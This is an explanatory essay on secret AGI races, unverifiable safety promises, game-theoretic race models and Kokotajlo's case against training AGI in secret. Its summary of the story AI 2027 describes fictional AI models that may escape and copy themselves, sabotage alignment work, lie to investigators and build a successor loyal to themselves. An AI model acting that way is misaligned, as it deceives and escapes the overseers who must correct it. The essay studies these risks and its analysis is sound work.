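# Secret competition to build AGI, with safety kept in-house and public promises that bind no one

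## The scenario and where it comes from

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. In one scenario for this race, the developers hide most of their research, handle safety internally, and make promises to the public and each other that no outsider can check.

The scenario comes from *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, an article and diagram that the Prague AI company GoodAI published in September 2018. GoodAI drew three possible futures from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, C1, and coloured the endings green for good, red for bad and orange for anything in between. It gave no probabilities and picked a few vivid and rather extreme cases to start a discussion, so the roadmap is a poor guide to what is likely and more useful for seeing which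 decisions lead to which outcomes.

### C1 and its three futures

GoodAI titled one of its futures "AI race: focus on safety". Developers in it see AGI mainly as a tool that will give its creator a large economic and social advantage, and only secondarily as a threat to human survival. So they keep most research private, and their alliances never grow past what GoodAI calls "superficial PR coalitions". Yet they do a lot of safety work, which separates the scenario from the usual picture of a reckless race. C1 may employ excellent safety researchers who do honest work, but outsiders have no way to tell.

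The scenario then splits in two. In the collaborative branch, a few rivals start working together on safety problems with little commercially at stake, learn to trust each other, and end up in an international organisation whose members share algorithms as well as safety research. GoodAI named it "United AI", after the United Nations, and saw early steps towards it in bodies such as the Partnership on AI, an industry group. It expected this branch to end well because all the world's talent could then work on safety features and testing.

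In the stealth branch, developers still do safety work but do not trust each other enough to share it. Several AGIs might then appear at about the same time, because of a leak, because rivals were close behind, or because a creator gave the technology away. Their owners might fight for absolute control, or they might settle into a stand-off like the one after the Second World War, with a separate AGI economy and a widening gap between people with and without access to it. Alternatively, C1 might keep AGI in-house through team culture and good security, and so hold a monopoly. The outcome would then depend on what C1 wants. It could conquer the world, share the proceeds or keep them. GoodAI also allows that C1 might leave Earth unnoticed to explore the universe.

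In this branch, GoodAI assumes that the private safety work succeeds, so each AGI does what its owner intends and the ending depends on the owner's motives. The branch omits the case where C1's safety team is sincere but wrong, which GoodAI leaves to a different future in which C1 deploys AGI in haste. There, C1 reaches AGI while others are still racing, grows anxious, releases the system before testing it adequately and loses control of it. If the AGI improves itself faster than its developers can follow, humans lose control of the future. If it improves more slowly, they may have time to regain control, and the groups hurt by the disruption push C1 and others into a safety consortium, so this future also leads to cooperation, but only after the accident.

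Until the day of deployment, the hasty race and the stealthy one would look much the same to an outsider, who would see a company that publishes little and says it takes safety seriously. The two differ in how C1 behaves under pressure, which depends partly on what it believes about its rivals' progress. A formal model of the race treats this problem mathematically.

In GoodAI's remaining scenario, AI develops gradually from narrow systems, built for particular tasks, to AGI. Developers practice trusting each other through a consortium on the safety of narrow systems, though GoodAI warned that a company pursuing only AGI might not join.

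The emphasis on trust goes back to two workshops in 2017. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), which followed a meeting in Prague that May, proposed that rivals build trust in small steps, beginning with low-stakes cooperation, and do safety research in the open. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting on a Tokyo workshop in October, emphasized predictability. They argued that actors who are open about their values and goals, and who act accordingly, are more likely to form lasting alliances. This is plausible, but anyone can publish admirable goals, and others can judge whether an actor's conduct matches them only if they can see that conduct.

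### Hidden research and in-house safety

The scenario combines hidden research, in-house safety, and promises without checks. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Frontier developers, companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence, normally keep some research hidden. At any time, such a company probably has a model that it has trained but not released to the public. It may also use that model internally for tasks such as writing code or helping with AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this practice, internal deployment, as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it.

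When a company releases a model publicly, users report problems, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal deployment produces none of this information, as Kwon and Casper point out, so a regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that testing the public products would not reveal large deployments that are not public.

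*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two commercial reasons for holding a model back. A developer that can automate its own researchers' work may gain more from that than from selling access, and withholding the model keeps rivals from exploiting it. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release. Safe Superintelligence, a company that advertises "one goal and one product", will very likely release nothing before it reaches superintelligence, which makes it close to the AGI-only developer GoodAI worried about. The unreleased models of 2026 provide more evidence.

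Developers can also keep work secret out of caution. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024. In the meantime it used the prototype for safety research, which Stix and colleagues commend. Developers also withhold details of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

A company that keeps its research secret can still let outsiders do some of the safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A developer can go further and admit an embedded evaluator, a member of an outside organisation who works inside the company with employee-like access and reports on its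 safety. Other industries have long had outside oversight. Kwon and Casper mention the US nuclear regulator's inspectors, who are stationed at power plants, and the trial protocols that drug companies must submit before and during testing. Neither arrangement requires a company to publish its trade secrets.

A developer might also publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, but run every safety test itself. Outsiders would then have the model without the evidence behind the decision to release it. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They give two reasons for distrusting companies that are "checking their own homework". Commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams to sign off early, and even an honest team may share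 its colleagues' blind spots and fail to foresee how its own system will go wrong in the world. In-house safety work can be very good, but outsiders can't tell whether it is without access.

### Promises, cheap talk and verification

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Many safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, started out as voluntary commitments. Other commitments are much looser. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the promises that companies made in 2023 into a scoring scheme. One of those promises was to support initiatives for educating and training students and workers. Its wording sets no amount, so it would be hard to say whether a company had kept it, even if the company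 had no secrets and was fully open to outside testers.

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true, and so proves nothing by itself. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such a statement can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two are equally likely, and wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. In the table, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

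| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, and she dislikes a job beyond her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, and she wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If a low-ability Sally dislikes a job beyond her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so Rayco can just ask. But suppose she wants the demanding job anyway, perhaps because it pays better. This changes only one number in the table, from 0 to 2. Sally now says "my ability is high" whether or not it is, so Rayco learns nothing from her answer and has to treat high and low ability as equally likely. The demanding job is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to Rayco on average, and the undemanding one ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, so Rayco gives Sally the undemanding job. If her ability is high, she gets 0 instead of 2 even though she told the truth.

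A developer's claim to be careful is also hard to believe, because careless developers want the public to think the same of them. Brundage and colleagues observe that careless developers can make similar claims at lower expense, since they have spent less on safety. The careful company has paid for the safety work but cannot get credit for it. A company's warning to rivals about an attack that would work on everybody's models is more believable, because the company has little to gain from a false alarm.

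Most cases lie in between. Farrell and Rabin also consider a case where Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that it gives her a job she can't do. What she says can then give Rayco rough information, which becomes less precise the more she wants to exaggerate. A company that fears lawsuits and lost customers is perhaps in this position, so its general assurances may be somewhat informative, but not enough to support a precise conclusion.

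A promise is more credible when breaking it would hurt whoever made it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a public commitment as a "costly signal" if the sender would suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking its word. Otherwise such a government could promise restraint, wait until it was far ahead, and then do as it liked. The same reasoning applies to companies. If AGI is worth anything like what its developers expect, a spell of bad press is a small loss by comparison. A breach also damages a company's reputation only if somebody notices it, which is less likely when the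 research is hidden. So although the parts of the scenario can occur separately, secrecy makes an unchecked promise even weaker.

Verification is the alternative to relying on reputation. Someone other than the promiser checks whether the promise has been kept, using evidence the promiser cannot easily fake. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification mechanisms as tools or processes that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, give the example of air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that support safety rather than on a manufacturer's publicity campaign.

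Besides access, this requires a promise precise enough for evidence to count against it. The sample claims in the same 2020 work include a promise to follow the data-use rules a company has specified and a promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor with the right records could test the first, but it is hard to see what record would settle the second.

"AGI" is one of the disputed terms here. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes that definition and argues that the term has no precise meaning and that definitions mostly suit the businesses offering them. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims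 of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

The meaning of AGI matters partly because promises depend on it. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. If the rival's research is secret and the two companies define AGI differently, nobody outside them could tell whether that condition had been met.

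Three questions therefore apply to any real case. What did the developer hide? What did it promise? And what could an outsider check?

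## What rivals can infer about each other in a race

How much safety a developer like C1 gives up for speed depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, in which a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. This seems to count against openness.

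### How the model works

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect this risk.

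A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, for enmity, is how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point, so µ shows how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, the teams usually differ by several points, and dropping every precaution seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, even a small cut in safety can decide the race.

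Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice, in three versions of the model. The versions differ in what the teams know.

In the no-information version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of all races when there are *n* equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.8, both choose a safety of 0.8.

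In the private-information version, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2. Weak teams take more risk than strong ones, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

In the public-information version, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again capped at 1. Two strong teams that are nearly equal in capability will therefore take almost no precautions, although either would have been fairly careful if it had known only its own capability.

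The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. But the report's abstract oversimplifies the results when it says that danger increases the more teams know. In the third row, public information is safer than private, and at that level of enmity it stays safer until µ reaches about 1.67. Extra competitors increase the danger here. With five teams instead of two, the third row becomes 60%, 72% and 67%.

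Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI organisations in 2013 came close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now know much more. They can test a rival's model on the day it comes out, which brings them closer to the scenario in which all teams know each other's capabilities, but they can't test whatever the rival is holding back.

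### A promise between two teams

Suppose two teams with *e* = 0.5 both know that one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses full safety, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. Its payoff is then almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win. The leader can foresee this and lowers its own safety to stay ahead, the follower lowers its safety again, and so on. When the leader's safety is *s*, the follower gets *s* − 0.3 from undercutting and 0.5*s* from losing. These are equal at *s* = 0.6, so the undercutting stops there. This matches the paper's rule, which gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

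Now suppose both teams promise full safety.

| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Both keep the promise | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Follower secretly cheats | about 0.35 | about 0.7 | about 30% |

Both teams do better if they both keep the promise, and the leader has no reason to break it because it wins anyway. But the follower can secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and get about 0.7 instead of 0.5. A leader who expects this will not stay at full safety either, so the promise fails unless somebody can check whether the teams are keeping it.

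The follower is tempted because it knows it is behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) averages the payoffs in the public version over all possible capabilities, which gives the payoff a firm would expect before it knew its place in the race. Each firm then has an equal chance of winning and an expected payoff proportional to average safety, so every firm would sign a binding promise at that stage. For two firms with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the expected payoff is 0.44 in the race and 0.75 with full safety.

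Armstrong and colleagues' model has no inspector, but one is easy to add. Suppose an inspection catches a cheating follower with probability *d*, early enough for the leader to respond, and the two then race as if they had never promised anything. Cheating gives the follower 0.7 × (1 − *d*) + 0.3 × *d*, which falls below 0.5 once *d* is above one half, so the inspection doesn't have to be perfect. In general, *d* must exceed *e*, whatever the size of the lead, so bitter rivals need much better inspections than friendly ones.

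A company caught ignoring safety can also lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who move faster by ignoring safety but risk the public finding out, in which case nobody adopts their product and they earn nothing. This penalty only affects a company that sells a product. A developer that keeps its best model for internal deployment has fewer customers to lose and is also harder to catch.

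### What a statement and an inspection do to a belief

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the follower is cutting corners. Out of 100 such followers, 20 are cutting corners and 80 are not. If the leader asks them to promise full safety, all 100 will promise, just as Sally claimed high ability whether or not she had it, so the leader's estimate stays at 20%.

If 20 of 100 followers cheat, an inspection that catches half of all cheats and never flags an honest follower would expose 10. The other 10 would be among the 90 followers that pass, so a follower that passes would have an 11% chance of being a cheat. If the inspection caught 90% of cheats, only 2 of the 82 followers that pass would be cheats, and the chance would fall to 2.4%.

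If the better inspection also wrongly flagged 5% of honest teams, it would flag 18 cheating teams and 4 honest ones, so nearly one accusation in five would be wrong. A leader that responded to accusations by cutting its own safety would then sometimes do so when its rival was honest.

Rivals can learn something from a company's agreement to be inspected, even before the inspection takes place. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from signalling, where some senders have more to lose by sending a message than others. Agreeing to an inspection is a signal in this sense, because a cheating company has more to lose from it than an honest one. Refusal is weaker evidence, because an honest company may want to protect its trade secrets.

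Duettmann, Afanasjeva, Armstrong and colleagues wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, that a developer close to AGI would find its assurances of safety "hard to prove" to others, both for technical reasons and because the parties might have different values. Yet they also recommended that companies signal cooperation through public statements, and gave OpenAI's charter as an example. Such statements may help rivals who already want to cooperate find each other, but they do nothing to stop the follower in the example.

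### Openness about capability and about safety

The model and the inspection example concern different facts, although the first seems to count against openness and the second in favour of it. In the public version of the model, the teams learn each other's capability, *c*, but never observe each other's safety, *s*, which they have to infer from the other side's incentives. A team that knows its rival's *c* can judge how close the race is, and therefore how much it could gain by cutting corners, but it needs to know *s* to tell whether the rival has kept a promise.

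In the worked example, both teams know the size of the lead from the start. That knowledge alone lowers the leader's safety to 0.6, and reliable knowledge of the follower's safety would let the leader raise it back to 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should sometimes keep what they know about their capabilities secret, but noted in a footnote that such secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

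The best arrangement in this model would reveal a team's precautions and hide its strength. Real companies would find the two hard to separate. Safety frameworks tie stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, so rivals who learn that a company has adopted its strictest safeguards can also infer that it has a very strong AI system. An inspector would need a way to confirm the precautions without revealing the capabilities.

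### Races that depend partly on luck

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this with a contest in which a higher score only improves a team's odds of winning. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, determines how much the odds improve. A team whose score is 0.3 above its rival's wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 86% if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches the original model.

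Public information now has two opposing effects. Teams compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports a similar pattern among states deploying risky technologies, where a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off unless it catches up. When luck plays a large part in the contest, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so the calming effect is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with *e* = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, and found public information safer than private when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Complete ignorance was still never worse than private information.

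Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He was bluffing, hoping the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. The Americans could not check the claim, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The researchers think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race.

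The paper's opposite case is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Everyone could see it, and it showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, so the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases show that the model's mechanisms are plausible, but they are a weak test of it because they were chosen to fit it, and because the danger in the missile race was mostly war, whereas the model is about accidents.

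Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. Physicists published their results on nuclear fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible, and began to conceal them once a bomb looked achievable. On this view, openness about capability helps early in a race and hurts near the end. They also warned that hype can increase the risk, because a team that thinks the race is almost over sees more to gain from cutting corners. In 2023 they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Companies that now speak of the AGI era believe, or want others to believe, that the race is in its decisive stage.

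Luck affects the incentive to race as well as the value of information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses the same kind of contest to examine when self-interest would lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The more uncertain the outcome, the less a head start is worth, which makes racing less attractive.

### Promises to slow down

Information about capability has a different role when the promise itself is about capability. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. The heads of several rival companies supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them.

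In one model of the race, two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* within that range. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, both can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. In the middle range, either outcome is possible, and both can keep to that pace because each knows that the other would race if it broke away.

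This threat depends on the other company noticing the breach, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay during which a company has a new model that its rivals can't see. A company that speeds up in secret gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5) and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work, and the company keeps it after its rival finds out. Pacing is then sustainable in the middle range only if the delay is short enough.

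In an example that uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations and assumes a constant risk for simplicity, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of a company's starting profit. Breaking the pact is worth less (0.34) if the rival sees it immediately, but more (0.42) if the rival never does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator who tracks internal research could shorten or remove the delay in detection.

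In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, at the same time, and cannot respond to each other, so knowing a rival's strength can only make them more or less reckless. When companies can respond to each other over months or years, the same knowledge can sustain an agreement. Whether revealing capability is dangerous therefore depends on what the companies have agreed to, if anything.

However, faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which each company can stop for good, and its rival learns of this after a random delay. Each company also suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the companies could agree to stop on the same day. But if each will soon find out whether the other has stopped, both are tempted to continue until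 they have confirmation, and if both do so, neither stops.

Still faster detection removes the problem, because a company can stop first and expect a rational rival to notice and follow. In one example, each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. They can no longer agree to stop together once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 units of the model's time, and stopping becomes workable again only below about 0.6. Faster monitoring could therefore be worse than slower monitoring if it is still not fast enough, at least for companies that barely trust each other.

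### What the models leave out

In all these models, companies know how safe they are. C1 may not know, because its safety team could be sincere but wrong. In that case, an inspection might be most useful to C1. In the original model, each increase in safety also slows a company by the same amount, although some safety work may make a system more useful.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's tests can cause harm, and found that the danger rises because each side suffers more from the other's carelessness and benefits less from its own care. That version seems closer to a world where several companies use powerful models internally before anyone has won.

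Many of the models have just two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part and that it takes the rate of progress in safety as given. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Committing firms to a course of action helps in some settings.

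Better information would not remove every reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: impatience for profits, risks that fall on others, and competition with rivals. Inspections can help with the competition, but a company that cares little about the distant future would hurry even without rivals. Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies in their model care only about profit, and that slowing down would be easier if companies also cared about harm to society.

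The models fix in advance who knows what, whereas real developers choose what to reveal. For a scenario about secrecy, this is the most important omission. A developer that is behind may exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev did, and one that is ahead may stay quiet so that nobody tries to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future research, so their model cannot predict whether a developer close to AGI would tell anyone.

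## The forecast that AGI would be trained in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a developer close to AGI would tell almost nobody. The paper came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI. By AGI, Kokotajlo means a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. He saw a good chance that someone would train one before the end of the decade.

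### How a delay becomes a secret

The argument begins with the delay between when a frontier capability first exists and when its developer announces it, which Kokotajlo guessed is typically three to nine months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before announcing it, in the middle of that range. Testing a model and preparing it for customers take time, so a developer can take this long without meaning to hide anything.

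Kokotajlo expects developers who have AGI to prolong the delay before the public finds out, while using it to automate their research and build stronger systems. Their leaders would worry about a public backlash, and about competitors who might race harder if they knew. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money.

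AGI might also be easier to keep secret than earlier projects. Google needed many engineers for Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and for Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees protested when they found out. A company whose AI does most of the research could limit knowledge of its newest system to a few teams, plus its leaders and security staff. Kokotajlo allows that he could be wrong. AGI would be hard to conceal if, for example, it had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

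A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on. In one decision Kokotajlo says they might face, researchers could redesign the system so that humans could monitor its thoughts, but this would cause a delay and make the model less powerful. The decision-makers would be tempted to conclude that the system probably isn't thinking anything terrible anyway. Kokotajlo also recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, then did some calculations and decided it was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes about AGI, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

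The officials in this group would come from the White House, and Kokotajlo thinks that even a company with bad intentions would want them there. If an employee spoke out and the president hadn't known about the project, the White House might panic and shut it down. A president who already knew, and who had been told that China must not get the technology, would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The White House could also help with security. But the president would need outside experts to judge the safety evidence, and each one brought in would add to the risk of a leak.

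This is the most speculative step, because it depends on how one president would react. If it is right, a company could truthfully say that the government knew about its work, even though Congress and the public knew nothing.

Kokotajlo sees two dangers in such a project. One is that the AGI is misaligned, with goals that differ from the ones its developers intended, and the people in charge don't realise it. Developers can often find and fix a fault by trial and error, as SpaceX does when a rocket blows up. But a system more capable than its developers might try to stop them from noticing a fault, so even one could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks undetected misalignment is the most likely result of secret development. His numerical guesses about seven types of misalignment are hard to use because they add up to 95% and he doesn't define two of the types.

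The other danger is that an AGI aligned with its owners' wishes would give the same small group unprecedented power. They could use the AGI to take over the government or for smaller abuses. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear being tried for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid a trial. GoodAI's stealth branch has a similar ending, in which C1 keeps AGI to itself and the outcome depends on what C1 wants.

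### Secrecy in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four co-authors had already told a version of this as a story in *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were later.

OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. This lag is separate from Kokotajlo's announcement delay, which has the same range and makes a company's lead hard to see from outside. *AI 2027* notes in a footnote that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 about a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. It argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 for some months.

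In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself onto other servers. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, although it also wants to focus on using Agent-2 for research. Safety researchers had been warning about this internal use, according to another footnote, and OpenBrain uses their warning as a reason not to inform the public.

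About 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain employs 200 of them, and the other 50 are government officials. Of the 200, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, which means getting a model's goals to match what its developers intend. Another 40 handle security, monitoring and the company's safety framework. The group also includes several Chinese spies, and in February China steals Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain's secrecy therefore keeps Agent-2's abilities hidden from the American public but not from China, the company's main foreign rival.

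The secrecy also shuts out allies. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but had defined deployment as release outside the company, so it can keep Agent-2 and its successor to itself without breaking its word. An outsider could have found this loophole just by reading the agreement.

OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March but waits until July to tell the public that it has achieved AGI and to release a smaller version of the model. By September, though, it has Agent-4, which is far better at AI research. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment work. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

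*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut it down. This deals with the misalignment, but power is then concentrated in a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, a few of whom fantasise about taking over the world.

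AI 2027 was written one period at a time without a particular ending in mind, and the slowdown branch was added later to show a more hopeful one. Both branches are informed guesses, so they can't show how likely it is that a real AGI would be misaligned or that anyone would notice. They do show how much might depend on a leak, because in both the public first hears about Agent-4 when one employee breaks the rules.

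### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He feared it would cause an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the fear about safety in many cases, since close rivals who know each other's strength may take almost no precautions.

In his 2025 essay, he argues that this race is happening anyway and that rivals are already going about as fast as they can, so an announcement would not speed them up much. In the model's terms, a team that has already cut its precautions to the minimum can't cut them further when it learns that its rival is close. If companies still have precautions left to cut, however, the worry remains that an announcement would lead them to do so.

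Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out about secret AGI training even if the American public does not. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, but he says Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He once thought the best protection against abuse of power was for good people to get to AGI first, but he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse the power it gave them.

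Finally, he had thought of openness too simply, with full secrecy at one end of a scale and the free release of weights and code at the other. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists can't download them. He made several proposals, and said he was less confident in them than in the argument:

- Chief executives should say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
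- Once a company's models reach certain benchmark scores, it should publish its best internal results on a public leaderboard.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers should get closely monitored access to every model the company still uses internally.
- The company should publish a safety case, a structured argument that its systems are safe enough, and keep it up to date. The public could comment on it, and employees could criticise it online without prior approval.

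The chief executives' promise would bind no one on its own. The leaderboard depends on the company reporting its own scores honestly, and the outside researchers can study only the models the company shows them. None of these measures would expose a model whose existence the company denied. An employee could, so employees' freedom to comment may matter more than its place at the end of the list suggests, if it covers correcting false claims about which models exist.

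Kokotajlo thinks these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety problem. OpenBrain has ten alignment researchers, and ten thousand outsiders would be a thousand times as many, although few would work on it full-time.

Kokotajlo has since asked for more transparency. In 2026, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* described an essay in which he and five co-authors call for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Taken literally, this would include the algorithms and training code, which his earlier list left out.

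### The case for secrecy

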